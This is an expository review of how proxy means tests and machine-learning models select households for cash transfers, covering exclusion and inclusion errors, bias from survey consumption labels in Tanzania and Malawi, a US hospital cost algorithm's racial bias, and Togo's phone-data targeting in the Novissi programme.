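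Errors fall as programmes cover more people. DFAT's *Targeting the Poorest*, an earlier study by Stephen Kidd and Emily Wylde for the Australian government, found errors of 44 to 55 percent at 20 percent coverage in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Rwanda and Sri Lanka. Development Pathways, the consultancy where Kidd works, reports that the same study found errors of 57 to 71 percent at 10 percent coverage and 35 to 43 percent at 30 percent. In Africa, Brown and colleagues found that the quota error fell from 51 to 32 percent when they counted the poorest 40 percent as poor, rather than the poorest 20 percent, and paid that many people. Some of this improvement is automatic, because a lottery would miss 80 percent of the poor at 20 percent coverage and 60 percent at 40 percent. But the formula also improves relative to a lottery, eliminating just over a third of the lottery's errors at 20 percent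 coverage and nearly half at 40 percent.

Defenders of the PMT can accept all this and still recommend it. The policy brief *Equity and Cash Transfers in Brazil Colombia Mexico* (AIR, 2026) associates wider coverage with lower exclusion errors, but notes that governments cannot always afford wider coverage and calls proxy means testing "particularly effective" among the available methods.

Some apparent errors may be mistakes in the survey. If a household forgets to report half of what it ate, it looks poor in the data, and leaving it out counts as an error in the formula. To reduce this problem, Brown and colleagues averaged each household's consumption over repeated interviews in five countries. The quota error fell in Malawi and Tanzania but rose in Ethiopia, Nigeria and Uganda, and the simple average across the five went from 51 to 50 percent. Random mistakes therefore seem to explain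 little of the error. Averaging cannot remove mistakes that the same households repeat at every interview. Jules Gazeaud's *A very poor means test?* finds that these non-random errors matter at a fixed line but have little effect under a quota.

### Moving errors and removing them

Least squares predicts the average consumption of households with the same traits. Quantile regression can predict a lower point in their range, such as the level that only a fifth of them fall below. This gives a lower score to a household whose traits usually go with modest comfort but sometimes with severe poverty. Brown and colleagues tried this method and also tried fitting the formula only to poorer households. The table gives averages for the nine countries. The shares selected in the three middle rows are approximate because they are derived from the average error rates.

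| Method | Selected, fixed line | Exclusion error, fixed line | Inclusion error, fixed line | Error, 20% quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 8% | 81% | 48% | 51% |
| Quantile regression at the 20th percentile | 42% | 19% | 62% | 51% |
| Least squares on the poorest 20% only | 91% | 0.4% | 78% | 66% |
| Least squares on the poorest 40% only | 50% | 16% | 67% | 55% |
| Least squares with a longer form | 11% | 64% | 36% | 46% |

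Quantile regression reduced exclusion error from 81 to 19 percent, but only by selecting five times as many people. When each formula had to select exactly 20 percent of people, both got 51 percent wrong. The quantile formula was no better at telling poor households from others, and a government could have had much the same result by keeping the old formula and raising the eligibility line. A formula fitted only to the poor missed almost nobody because it selected about nine people in ten, and it ranked households worse than the original did.

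The quota error measures how much the quantile method improves prediction better than the exclusion error does, because it holds the number of recipients constant. The fall in exclusion error, reported alone, would make the improvement look large.

Removing errors requires better information. The longer form, in the last row, lowered the quota error by five points with almost twice as many variables, including electricity, water source and household assets. Brown and colleagues then added questions on food shortages and recent shocks for the countries that had them, but the further improvement was negligible. Collecting information also uses money that could go to transfers. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues model this choice for Ethiopia, where a programme can spend on collecting data from more households, paying more households, or making larger payments.

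Accepting more inclusion errors to reduce exclusion errors may still be worthwhile if leaving out a poor household does more harm than paying one that is slightly better off. *Shooting a Moving Target* (2024) tests this with a sample of households from Colombia's social registry, interviewed before, during and after the 2020 economic crisis. Relaxing the eligibility line reduced exclusion errors, increased inclusion errors and raised the study's measure of social welfare. Updating the household data without changing the line did not raise that measure.

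### How much poverty the errors leave

Brown and colleagues compared the methods' effects on poverty by giving each the same budget, equal to the total amount by which the poor fall short of the poverty line. With perfect information, that budget would end poverty. The poverty rate started at 20 percent. A PMT that made equal payments per person to every household below the line reduced it to 16.3 percent on average. Paying everyone in the country the same amount reduced it to 17.1 percent, and paying households for each child under 14, up to three children, reduced it to 17.0 percent. Quantile regression reduced it further than any of these, to 15.5 percent.

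In Ethiopia, Malawi and Mali, the basic proxy means test (PMT) did worse than paying everyone. The PMT looks somewhat better on the depth of poverty. The average shortfall below the poverty line, as a share of that line and counting the non-poor as zero, fell from 5.1 percent to 3.7 percent under the PMT and to 4.1 percent under universal payments. But these comparisons leave out the cost of visiting households and running the test.

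Paying each selected household in proportion to its predicted shortfall reduced the Watts index, a poverty measure that gives extra weight to the poorest, only from 0.067 to 0.066. Equal payments to the same households reduced it to 0.048. The households predicted to be poorest got the most money, but the predictions were too inaccurate to reliably identify the neediest.

Delay weakens the case for the PMT further. In five countries with repeated surveys, Brown and colleagues fitted the formula in one round and used it a year or two later. Poverty after transfers was then about 19 percent, compared with 17 percent if everyone received the same payment. Errors under the fixed line also varied widely, with 96 percent of the poor missed in Nigeria and 24 percent in Malawi. With a quota, the formula missed 48 percent in Nigeria and 59 percent in Malawi. This is probably because the general level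 of recorded consumption changed between surveys, which moves everyone up or down relative to a fixed line but does not change their ranking.

Governments can also ask communities to identify the poor. *Enhancing Poverty Targeting with Spatial Machine Learning* (Gonzales Martinez and Cooray, 2025) summarizes Schnitzer and Stoeffler's comparison of this method with the PMT in six Sahel countries. The PMT identified poor households better than communities did, though neither method worked well where most people were similarly poor. A review published by the Church of Sweden reports that a Rwandan programme using community selection missed 97 percent of the people it was meant for, while Brazil's Bolsa Família, which uses a simple means test, missed 44 percent. Both figures come from running programmes and include every kind of error, so they are not directly comparable with simulated ones.

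Brown and colleagues found that exclusion error predicted the poverty remaining after PMT-targeted transfers better than inclusion error did. Across the nine countries, an exclusion error ten points higher was associated with a poverty rate 0.9 points higher after transfers. For inclusion error, the corresponding difference was 0.3 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. An earlier study by Ravallion of a cash programme in China had also pointed to exclusion error. R², which practitioners often focus on, only weakly predicted the poverty rate after transfers, although it did better for measures of how deep poverty was.

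The regression covers only nine countries, and its pattern depends on those with the highest exclusion errors. In the five countries with exclusion errors above 80 percent, poverty after transfers ranged from 16.5 percent in Tanzania to 20 percent in Mali. In the other four, exclusion errors ranged from 55 to 75 percent, but poverty after transfers only varied between 14.9 and 15.3 percent. The regression therefore mainly shows that a programme does little to reduce poverty when it reaches fewer than a fifth of the poor. A government choosing between formulas with exclusion errors of 55 and 75 percent would learn little from it about how the choice would affect the poverty rate. Because the regression compares whole countries, it also can't show whether a national error rate predicts which group within a country loses.

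### What machine learning changes

A standard regression gives a metal roof the same weight everywhere unless analysts specify otherwise. Tree-based models repeatedly split households by their traits, so the effect of a metal roof on the prediction can differ between cities and villages. In principle, this could help with groups whose poverty looks different from the national pattern.

Machine learning has brought small gains on ordinary survey data. *Machine Learning Models That Are Commonly Used*, a section of the World Bank's 2022 review of targeting, describes a test by Areias and colleagues of 19 algorithms on 17 African surveys. Most differences in performance were under 5 percent, and the best algorithm depended on how the programme selected people. On measures that give weight to finding the poor, one algorithm designed to be less sensitive to outliers was among the best when the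 programme used a fixed line and among the worst when it used a quota.

Noriega-Campero and colleagues (2020) achieved larger reductions in error in Costa Rica and Colombia. In simulated programmes that covered as many people as there were poor people, errors fell from about 30 to 24 percent in Costa Rica and from about 38 to 28 percent in Colombia. Their models had better data than most, because the researchers pooled several years of surveys, matched them to verified income records, and derived new variables from the answers about individual household members. According to *Machine Learning Models That Are Commonly Used*, a linear model with the new variables outperformed a tree-based model without them. Most of the improvement therefore came from the information rather than the algorithm.

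Gonzales Martinez and Cooray also added information, about geography. They grouped neighbouring Indonesian districts, fitted a separate model to each group and gave the models data on surrounding areas. With the poverty line at the 40th percentile, exclusion error was 20 percent, compared with 28 percent for standard machine learning.

Noriega Campero (2019), in *Human and artificial intelligence in decision systems for social development*, estimates that machine learning could extend social programmes to nearly a million more people in two Latin American countries without a larger budget. The thesis also reports that the machine-learning rules, though more accurate, produced disparities between population groups, as did the existing rules.

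The share of poor people a program reaches can depend on how it allocates payments as well as on its prediction model. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* simulates a small budget in the same nine African countries, with about 40 percent of people counted as poor. Least squares and a tree-based model predicted consumption about equally well. But when payments were set as if the predictions were exact, the least-squares version reached 7 percent of the poor and the tree-based version 11 percent. Another rule, which used the least-squares predictions but accounted for their uncertainty, reached 12.3 percent.

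That third rule paid 19.6 percent of people living on less than half the poverty line, compared with 12.1 percent when payments were based directly on the least-squares predictions. It closed about the same share of their total shortfall, 2.8 percent compared with 3.0 percent, because it made smaller payments to more people. Judged by exclusion error, the third rule would be clearly better for the poorest, although as a group they received no more help.

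*What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) proposes learning payments directly from household traits, without separately predicting average consumption. The method chooses payments to minimize a loss that depends on living standards after the transfer.

### Which households recur

In these studies, the formula misses the very poorest more consistently than any other group. It overestimated the consumption of the poorest fifth in all nine African countries, and Kidd and colleagues also report higher errors among the poorest. There is less evidence on groups defined by age, place, household size or ethnicity, and it is mixed.

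Brown and colleagues' results give little sign that the national formula served households with an elderly or disabled member worse than others. Its quota error for these households was 50 percent, close to the 51 percent average for everyone. However, the group mixes pensioners living alone with large families that include a grandparent, and these could have very different errors. Fitting a separate formula to the group reduced its quota error from 50 to 47 percent. Under the fixed line, exclusion error fell from 74 to 70 percent and inclusion error from 40 to 37 percent. A separate formula for households with children under five also brought only a modest improvement.

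Accuracy differed more between town and country. When Brown and colleagues fitted separate formulas, average R² was 0.54 for urban households and 0.41 for rural ones, with the rural formula weaker in seven of the nine countries. As the previous section explained, lower accuracy would hurt poor rural households if poverty were equally common in both places, but it is usually more common in rural areas. Suppose that 30 percent of rural people and 10 percent of urban people are poor. Under the normal model, with these R² values and a fixed line, the formulas miss 54 percent of the rural poor and 73 percent of the urban poor. Rural predictions shrink toward a lower average, which is closer to the line. This outweighs their lower accuracy, so an auditor who knew only that the formula was less accurate for rural households would probably misjudge which group's poor are missed more often.

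In the surveys from Tanzania and Malawi that Dietrich and colleagues studied, small households fared worse. Results like this depend on how analysts adjust for household size. Consumption per person counts a baby the same as an adult, which makes large families with young children look poorer than they would under a measure that gives children less weight. Brown and colleagues tried such a measure and found little improvement in targeting overall, but changing the measure can change which households count as poor.

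CDEP's *What Do Policies Value?* (2023) describes an audit of PROGRESA, a Mexican cash programme, by Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight. The programme ranked indigenous households higher for aid than other households. This does not establish that it missed fewer of the indigenous poor, since indigenous households may have ranked higher because a larger share of them were poor. The African forms included the household's religion and the sex of its head, but the main results of Brown and colleagues do not include error rates by either.

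Some people are poor even though the household they live in is not. An investigation described in IJNet's *Uncovering algorithmic harm in Peru's pension program* found that Peru's proxy means test classifies older people as not needing support if the relatives they live with have some income or assets, even when those relatives give them nothing. Pulitzer Center's *MIDIS Creates a Channel To Report Errors That Can Exclude You* (2025) reports that errors in the targeting system removed thousands of older people in extreme poverty from the country's Pension 65 programme. The government has since allowed anyone to report such errors.

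Brown and colleagues studied 30 African countries and found that many undernourished women and children live with a male household head who is not underweight. About half of undernourished women and children live outside the poorest 40 percent of households. Unequal sharing within households is one reason. Another is that poor and better-off families in the same area often face the same diseases. A survey simulation cannot count undernourished people in better-off households as exclusion errors, because it assigns everyone in a household the same consumption and so treats them as equally poor.

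## Experiments on the label: what happens when the training measure is itself biased

A held-out test cannot reveal label bias, because the test households misreport their consumption in the same way as the training households. Testing on more households from the same survey does not help. To detect the bias, researchers need a second, more accurate measure of consumption.

### Eight ways to record consumption

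*Methods of Household Consumption Measurement through Surveys* (Beegle, De Weerdt and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment that provides such a measure. It ran in seven districts of Tanzania from September 2007 to August 2008. In each of 24 communities per district, the survey team listed all households and randomly assigned three of them to each of eight questionnaires. The final sample had 4,029 households. Because the assignment was random, differences in average reported consumption between the eight groups come from the questionnaires.

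In five of the questionnaires, one person recalled what the household had consumed. In two, the household kept a single diary for 14 days. In the last, every adult kept a personal diary, with a local assistant visiting daily and an interviewer every other day. The researchers treat the personal diary as the benchmark because it depends least on memory and on one person's knowledge of everyone else's spending. However, they had no direct record of actual consumption.

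| Questionnaire | Consumption per person, compared with the personal diary | Further difference for each additional adult | People below $1.25 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall: 58 foods, past 14 days | −15% | −12% | 62.8% |
| Recall: 58 foods, past 7 days | −4% | −10% | 54.9% |
| Recall: 17 main foods, past 7 days, scaled up | −7% | −8% | 55.1% |
| Recall: 11 food groups, past 7 days | −25% | −6% | 66.8% |
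| Recall: 58 foods, "usual" month | −19% | −8% | 64.6% |
| Household diary, frequent visits | −16% | −4% | 59.5% |
| Household diary, few visits | −13% | −4% | 55.6% |
| Personal diary | – | – | 47.5% |

Recall questionnaires understate consumption most in households with many adults. The person who answers may not know about the snacks, cigarettes, phone credit and bus fares that the others buy away from home. Children add less to the understatement, probably because they mostly eat shared meals at home. The effect of an additional adult was statistically significant for four of the five recall questionnaires and for neither household diary. One person usually fills in a household diary too, so recall questionnaires probably miss consumption partly because it is hard to remember what many people consumed, and not only because the respondent never knew about it.

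A good average can hide errors that grow with household size. The 7-day recall of 58 foods came within 4 percent of the benchmark overall, but its shortfall grew by about 10 percent with each additional adult. Errors can cancel in the average because people forget some purchases and count others they made before the week began. On the World Bank's Development Impact blog, the researchers called it "very tempting" to recommend this questionnaire based on its average.

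Personal diaries are too expensive for most national surveys, costing six to ten times as much per household as a recall interview by Beegle and colleagues' estimate. Less intensive diaries may not improve on recall. *Measuring Poverty in Tanzania* (Amankwah, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) compared a 14-day food diary with two kinds of 7-day recall in a nationally representative experiment. The diary captured a wider variety of foods but recorded significantly lower total consumption, and poverty rates differed little. The case for the earlier benchmark therefore depends on its use of individual diaries and close supervision.

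### Fewer exclusions but a larger loss

Dietrich and colleagues used the Tanzanian data to test how much the training label matters. They trained one proxy means test on households that had answered recall questions and another on households that had kept diaries. Both tests used the same traits and the same method, gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the ones before it. They then applied both tests to the same 300 held-out diary households.

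A similar comparison used a Malawian survey that interviewed 11,280 households over the course of a year. In the harvest months 61 percent of households were poor, and in the lean months 69 percent. One formula was fitted to lean-season interviews and another to harvest-season interviews, and both were tested on 1,125 harvest-season households. Each season's poverty label is correct but describes only half the year.

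The figures below come from household counts in the working paper by Dietrich and colleagues. The budget is one unit per household that is actually poor, and the programme divides it equally among all households predicted to be poor.

| Training label | Actually poor | Predicted poor | Classified correctly | Exclusion error | Inclusion error | Units per recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanzania, recall | 39% | 53% | 70% | 21% | 42% | 0.74 |
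| Tanzania, diary | 39% | 39% | 72% | 36% | 36% | 1.01 |
| Malawi, lean season | 60% | 76% | 76% | 6% | 26% | 0.79 |
| Malawi, harvest season | 60% | 64% | 80% | 13% | 18% | 0.94 |

The counts show that the Tanzanian figures of 70 and 72 percent are overall accuracy, although the journal article calls them precision. Precision, the share of selected households that are poor, was 58 percent for the recall formula and 64 percent for the diary formula.

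An auditor who looked only at exclusion error would choose the recall formula in Tanzania and the lean-season formula in Malawi. Dietrich and colleagues find that both of these lose more social welfare than the alternatives. Their measure gives each unit of money a weight of

(z / c)^ρ

where z is the poverty line, c is the household's consumption and ρ is how strongly a society dislikes inequality. If ρ is zero, every household has a weight of 1 and it makes no difference who gets the money.

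Suppose the poverty line is 100 and two households consume 50 and 125. With ρ at 1, their weights are 2 and 0.8. A programme with 10 units to spend produces 20 units of welfare if it pays only the poor household, and 8 if it pays only the other, a loss of 60 percent. If a formula wrongly predicts that both are poor, each gets 5 units and total welfare is 10 + 4 = 14. The exclusion error is then zero, but the programme still loses 30 percent of the possible welfare.

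The same thing happened on a larger scale in Tanzania. The recall formula found 93 of the 118 poor households, and the diary formula found 75. But the recall formula also selected 66 households that were not poor, so only 69 of the 118 units reached poor households, compared with 76 under the diary formula. Measured against perfect targeting, the recall formula's welfare loss was up to 5 percentage points larger than the diary formula's. Nearly 30 percent of its total loss therefore came from the training label, which a test against recall data would not have shown. When Dietrich and colleagues used only the personal diaries as the benchmark, the share rose to almost half, though that test covered only 105 households.

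One weakness of the welfare measure is that it favours formulas that make a few large payments. Since each weight multiplies the payment, total welfare equals the budget times the average weight of the recipients. The hundredth unit paid to a family counts as much as the first, so the best programme would give everything to the single poorest household. If extra money does less good as a family receives more of it, spreading the budget would reduce welfare by less than these results suggest, and the recall formula's lower exclusion error would matter more.

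### Why small households lose

The recall formula's extra welfare loss was about 8 points among households of five or fewer people and less than 3 points among larger ones. This is probably because large households under-report the most, which makes small ones look better off by comparison.

This result is less certain than the overall one because only about 50 of the 300 test households were both small and poor. The diary label also combines personal diaries with the two kinds of household diary, which are themselves biased. Beegle and colleagues found that household diaries recorded about 29 percent less consumption than personal diaries when urban households received few visits, but they found no significant difference in rural areas. A formula trained on the combined diaries could therefore overestimate poverty among urban households.

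Dietrich and colleagues also repeated the Tanzanian test with total consumption divided by the square root of household size, which adjusts for what large households save by sharing. Recall bias then accounted for 80 percent of the welfare loss among small households, up from about 40 percent.

In Malawi, with ρ at 0.7, the lean-season formula lost almost 5 points more than the harvest-season formula, and more than two-thirds of the difference fell on smaller households. Their living standards vary more over the year. Between harvest and the lean months, poverty rises by 11 points among smaller households and 7 points among larger ones. The two formulas classified 16 percent of smaller households differently, compared with 5 percent of larger ones. Household size also changes as people come and go. Using monthly phone surveys, Dietrich and colleagues estimated that these changes affect the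 classification of small households about twice as much as they affect that of large ones.

### A more accurate model that does worse

Dietrich and colleagues also compared gradient boosting with an ordinary linear formula on the full Malawian data. The boosted model explained more of the variation in consumption in the test data (62 percent compared with 58) and classified slightly more households correctly (81 percent compared with 80), but it led to a greater welfare loss.

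The boosted model predicted that 1,568 of the 2,255 test households were poor, but the actual number was 1,436. Under a fixed budget, every extra recipient reduces the payment to the others. If every selected household received one full unit, whatever the total cost, the boosted model would do better than the linear one. Dietrich and colleagues had both models select the same share of households and found that payment size had caused most of the gap between them. The boosted model therefore probably ranked households about as well as the linear model, and the loss came from applying a fixed cutoff to its predictions.

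### When ranking protects against label bias

*Proxy Means Testing Vulnerability to Measurement Errors?* (Gazeaud, 2020) used the same Tanzanian experiment to compare formulas trained on the benchmark diaries with formulas trained on the other questionnaires. The less accurate labels reduced predictive performance by 5 to 27 percent. With the poverty line fixed at $1.25 a day, they increased targeting errors by 10 to 34 percent. These are relative increases, so an error rate of 30 percent would rise to between 33 and 40 percent. When the programme selected a set share of households, such as the poorest 30 percent, the effects were small and mostly not statistically significant.

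If every household understates its consumption by the same proportion, the ranking stays the same, so a fixed quota selects the same households. The ranking can also stay the same if the errors grow with consumption. *A very poor means test?* cites evidence that survey errors tend to be negatively correlated with true consumption, which narrows the gaps between households' recorded consumption without necessarily changing their order.

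Ranking does not give this protection when one group under-reports more than another. Suppose a country has equal numbers of small and large families with the same distribution of true consumption, and a fifth of each group is poor. The formula explains half the variation within each group. Under-reporting lowers recorded log consumption by 0.3 standard deviations, either for everyone or for large families only. The figures follow from the normal model.

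| Who under-reports | Rule | Small families selected | Large families selected | Small families: exclusion error | Large families: exclusion error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Fixed line | 12% | 12% | 61% | 61% |
| Everyone | Fixed line | 22% | 22% | 39% | 39% |
| Large families | Fixed line | 12% | 22% | 61% | 39% |
| Nobody, or everyone | 20% quota | 20% | 20% | 43% | 43% |
| Large families | 20% quota | 14% | 26% | 55% | 34% |

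Under the quota, the overall exclusion error rises only from 43 to 44 percent when large families under-report, because nearly as many poor large families gain places as poor small families lose them. A study that measured only the overall rate would find almost no effect, even though the two groups' exclusion errors now differ by about 21 points. Gazeaud's result for fixed shares therefore does not rule out harm to small households.

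The fixed line treats small families better than a quota here in one respect. When large families gain places because of their under-reporting, small families lose places under a quota but not under the fixed line. Small families still lose money under the fixed line if the budget is fixed, because the programme has to divide it among more recipients.

The size of the bias in this example is plausible for Tanzania. Beegle and colleagues found that each additional adult lowered a household's rank by about three percentile places when the household recalled its consumption of 58 foods over 7 or 14 days instead of keeping personal diaries. A shift of 0.3 standard deviations moves a household about eight places, slightly less than the effect of three additional adults. Few other household traits changed the ranking much, so a government using a quota in a similar setting would have more reason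 to worry about household size than about schooling or wealth. Best-of-n also selects by rank, so it would not protect users whose preferences are misrepresented by the raters' choices.

### A hospital algorithm that predicted cost

Even a label that is measured accurately, unlike the one in Tanzania, can be the wrong thing to measure. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found this problem in a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to choose patients for care-management programmes. These programmes offer extra attention from nurses and more appointments to people with complex needs. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims to predict a patient's total medical costs the next year. Its developers had left race out of the inputs.

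The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

Black and White patients with similar scores had similar costs, the label the algorithm was trained to predict. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5 percent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An audit of cost predictions by race would have found little disparity.

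Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. A count of diagnoses could understate illness among people who see doctors less often, but clinical measurements also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol.

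The difference arose because health systems spent an average of $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had fewer operations in hospital and fewer specialist appointments, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, including transport, work and childcare, and to lower trust in the health system and doctors' perceptions of Black patients. An algorithm that predicted costs accurately would count the effects of all these factors as lower need.

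To estimate how many patients this affected, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. Black patients' share of those automatically identified for the programme rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. A hospital could not achieve this just by changing the label, because the simulation used each patient's actual number of conditions, which a model would have to predict.

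In a separate experiment, the researchers changed the label. Using the same method and again leaving out race, they trained new models to predict total costs, avoidable costs from emergencies and hospital stays, and the number of active chronic conditions. All three models predicted each of the outcomes reasonably well. They differed most on total costs, where the 3 percent of patients ranked highest by the cost model accounted for 16.5 percent of all spending, compared with 12.1 percent for the chronic-condition model. But the Black share of this top group was 14.1 percent with the cost label and 26.7 percent with the chronic-condition label. Selecting by percentile sets a fixed quota, so ranking patients did not prevent this disparity.

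Human review corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. The expected share would have been 18.3 percent if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 29.2 percent if it had enrolled the same number of patients by predicted chronic conditions.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) notes that these findings come from one algorithm at one academic medical centre and may not apply elsewhere. Obermeyer and colleagues argue that the approach is typical, and report that the Society of Actuaries judged ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. The bias is likely to run in the same direction wherever cost stands in for need and one group has worse access to care. Its size depends on the gap in access, which other hospitals would have to measure.

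*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) suggests that this comparison need not take much data. It tested a method for choosing between labels, using a sample of 1,024 patients with equal numbers of Black and White people. It reports that this sample, 3 percent of the available records, was enough to identify the least biased of three labels: total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions. The method can only choose among outcomes that a hospital already records, so it would not help if all of them understated one group's illness to the same degree.

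## Phone and satellite predictions: audits by group, and people the data do not cover

A household survey can count the poor people a formula would miss, because interviewers visit them whatever their score. Phone records can't be used this way, since a person who makes no calls leaves no data to score. An audit of phone-based scores can therefore find that women and men with phones fare equally well, even when far fewer women than men receive aid. The best-documented case is Togo's Novissi programme. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues helped the government extend the programme to rural areas and then evaluated the result in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022).

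### How Novissi chose its recipients

Togo's government launched Novissi in April 2020 for informal workers around the capital, Lomé. It identified them from the occupations listed in the voter registry, and about 510,000 people received payments in this phase. In November, the government and the charity GiveDirectly extended the programme to the rural poor. Togo had no household registry, and its last census, from 2011, contained no data on wealth.

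The first step used other researchers' estimates of the relative wealth of every 2.4-kilometre square of land, made with a model trained on satellite images and on surveys from neighbouring countries. Aiken and colleagues averaged these estimates, weighted by population, for each of Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative units. The programme covered only the 100 poorest cantons, home to about one in seven registered voters, so even very poor people living elsewhere were ineligible.

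The second step was a phone survey in September 2020 of subscribers whose phone activity suggested that they lived in those cantons. About 35 percent of the numbers led to a completed interview, giving a sample of 8,915 people. The interviews were too short to record consumption, so the researchers asked about household traits and used a PMT to estimate consumption from the answers. This PMT had explained about 48 percent of the variation in log consumption in an earlier national survey.

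Next, the researchers trained a gradient boosting model to predict the PMT estimate from about a thousand measures of phone use, so the model's label was itself a prediction. They then used the model to score every subscriber on Togo's two networks.

The last step was to set the cut-off. The budget covered 29 percent of the people who registered in the eligible cantons, so the programme aimed to pay the 29 percent with the lowest scores.

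### How well phone scores found the poor

Aiken and colleagues simulated this quota on the phone survey, which represents subscribers in the eligible cantons, and on a national survey from 2018 and 2019, in which interviewers recorded consumption in person.

| Selection rule | Exclusion error, 100 poorest cantons | Exclusion error, national simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records with machine learning | 53% | 50% |
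| Farm workers first | 59% | 48% |
| Poorest prefectures (40 larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Informal workers first, as in Lomé | 78% | 76% |
| Lottery | 70% | 71% |
| PMT | – | 37% |

In the rural cantons, the phone scores beat every alternative the government could have used. Those alternatives had exclusion errors of 59 to 78 percent, but the upper end is a weak standard because the original rule for informal workers did worse than a lottery. The researchers constructed the next-best rule, paying farm workers first, for comparison, and it did slightly better than phone records in the national simulation.

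A good proxy means test (PMT) would have missed 37 percent of poor people nationally, compared with 50 percent for the phone scores. But Togo could not have run one in 2020 without first visiting households. The 37 percent is a best case, since the researchers fitted and tested the PMT on the same survey, and a PMT in use loses accuracy as its data age.

The 53 percent figure measures how often phone scores miss people whom a PMT counts as poor, not how often they miss people with low consumption. The two scores had a correlation of 0.41, for which the normal model used earlier gives an exclusion error of 53 percent, the same as observed. But even a PMT that the researchers built specially for rural Togo explained only 17 percent of the variation in rural consumption. If phone records reflected consumption only through the traits in such a PMT, their correlation with consumption would be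 about 0.17, and the programme would miss about 64 percent of the poor, compared with 71 percent under a lottery.

This calculation is pessimistic, because phone use may reflect aspects of consumption that a PMT leaves out. In the national data, measuring accuracy against the PMT instead of consumption made every method look more accurate, but did little to change how phone scores compared with the other methods. The ranking of methods in the rural cantons is therefore more trustworthy than the 53 percent figure.

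### The audit by group

Aiken and colleagues used two measures to compare groups defined by the household head's sex, ethnicity, religion, age, disability, marital status and number of children.

The first measure, called demographic parity in the paper, is the share of a group that the rule selects minus the share that is actually poor. A positive number means the group gets more places than it has poor people. The second, the rank residual, is the gap between a person's rank by phone score and their rank by consumption, divided by the number of people. It shows whether the scores tend to place a group too high or too low.

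On these measures, women were not systematically more likely than men to be wrongly excluded, and no ethnic group was excluded significantly more often than others. Accuracy differed slightly between groups, but the largest departures from parity came from geographic rules.

However, neither measure gives a group's exclusion error. Demographic parity equals the number of people wrongly included minus the number wrongly excluded, divided by the size of the group, so the two kinds of mistake can cancel. Suppose two groups each have 100 people, of whom 29 are poor, and the programme selects 29 people from each. If 20 of those selected are poor in the first group and 8 in the second, both groups have perfect parity, but their exclusion errors are 31 and 72 percent. Rank residuals can also average zero in both groups while individual errors are much larger in one, as in the earlier example of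 town and herding households. Aiken and colleagues plotted the whole spread of the residuals by sex and ethnicity, which offers some protection against this second problem.

The audit also used the national survey, because the phone survey had not recorded all the group characteristics. It therefore tested a hypothetical national programme, using a model trained on older data, rather than the scores that decided who was paid in the 100 cantons. Its comparison of women with men covered only household heads. This left out married women whose husbands headed the household, although Novissi paid individuals and these women could have applied themselves.

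### Whom the audit covered

The national survey included 6,171 households. Of these, 4,618 gave a phone number, and 4,171 of the numbers appeared in the operators' records for the relevant months. The audit covered only those 4,171 households, or 68 percent of those surveyed.

| Households in the national survey | Number | Average consumption per person per day |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a number that matched phone records | 4,171 | $2.59 |
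| Gave a number that did not match | 447 | $2.21 |
| Gave no number | 1,553 | $1.75 |

The 2,000 households outside the audit consumed about $1.85 per person per day on average, 28 percent less than those inside it. Some of them had phones but had not given a number, since interviewers asked for numbers only to make follow-up calls and people could refuse. The audit could not have detected any harm to the households outside it.

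Aiken and colleagues explain that they left these households out because Novissi paid through mobile money, so people without phones could not have received it under any selection rule. Excluding them is fair when comparing phone scores with geographic rules in a programme that pays by phone, but the resulting comparison does not help a government decide whether to pay by phone.

### Six ways to be left out

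The researchers did examine these other losses separately. They list six conditions that a poor person in an eligible canton had to meet.

| Condition | Estimated share who met it |
|---|---|
| Had a SIM card and access to a phone | 50–85% |
| Had used the SIM recently enough to have a score | 72–97% |
| Had a voter ID | 83–98% |
| Knew about the programme and tried to register | 35–46% |
| Succeeded in registering | 72% |
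| Had a phone score low enough to qualify, if poor | 47% |

The ranges mostly reflect disagreement between sources. For example, the 50 percent figure for phone access is the share of rural individuals who owned a phone, and the 85 percent figure is the share of all households with at least one. To register, people had to type answers into a menu on a basic phone. Those who succeeded needed four attempts on average, and more than a quarter of those who tried never completed registration.

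More people dropped out by not trying to register than at any other step. If the six conditions were independent, multiplying the shares would imply that between 4 and 13 percent of the poor in these cantons received money. But the conditions are not independent. People without a voter ID may also be less likely to have a phone, and multiplying would then count the same person's exclusion twice. Those who tried to register were also poorer than average, and among people who had a voter ID and registered successfully, the phone scores identified 61 percent of the poor, compared with 47 percent among all those surveyed. The true share could therefore be higher, but the exclusion error of 53 percent clearly accounts for only some of the poor people who were left out.

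### Equal accuracy and unequal phones

In the national survey, 33 percent of rural women owned a phone, compared with 71 percent of rural men. Suppose these figures also hold among the poor, and that the phone scores identify 47 percent of poor phone owners of either sex.

| | Rural women | Rural men |
|---|---|---|
| Own a phone | 33% | 71% |
| Poor phone owners whom the scores find | 47% | 47% |
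| All poor people whom the scores find | 16% | 33% |
| Exclusion error among phone owners | 53% | 53% |
| Exclusion error among all poor people | 84% | 67% |

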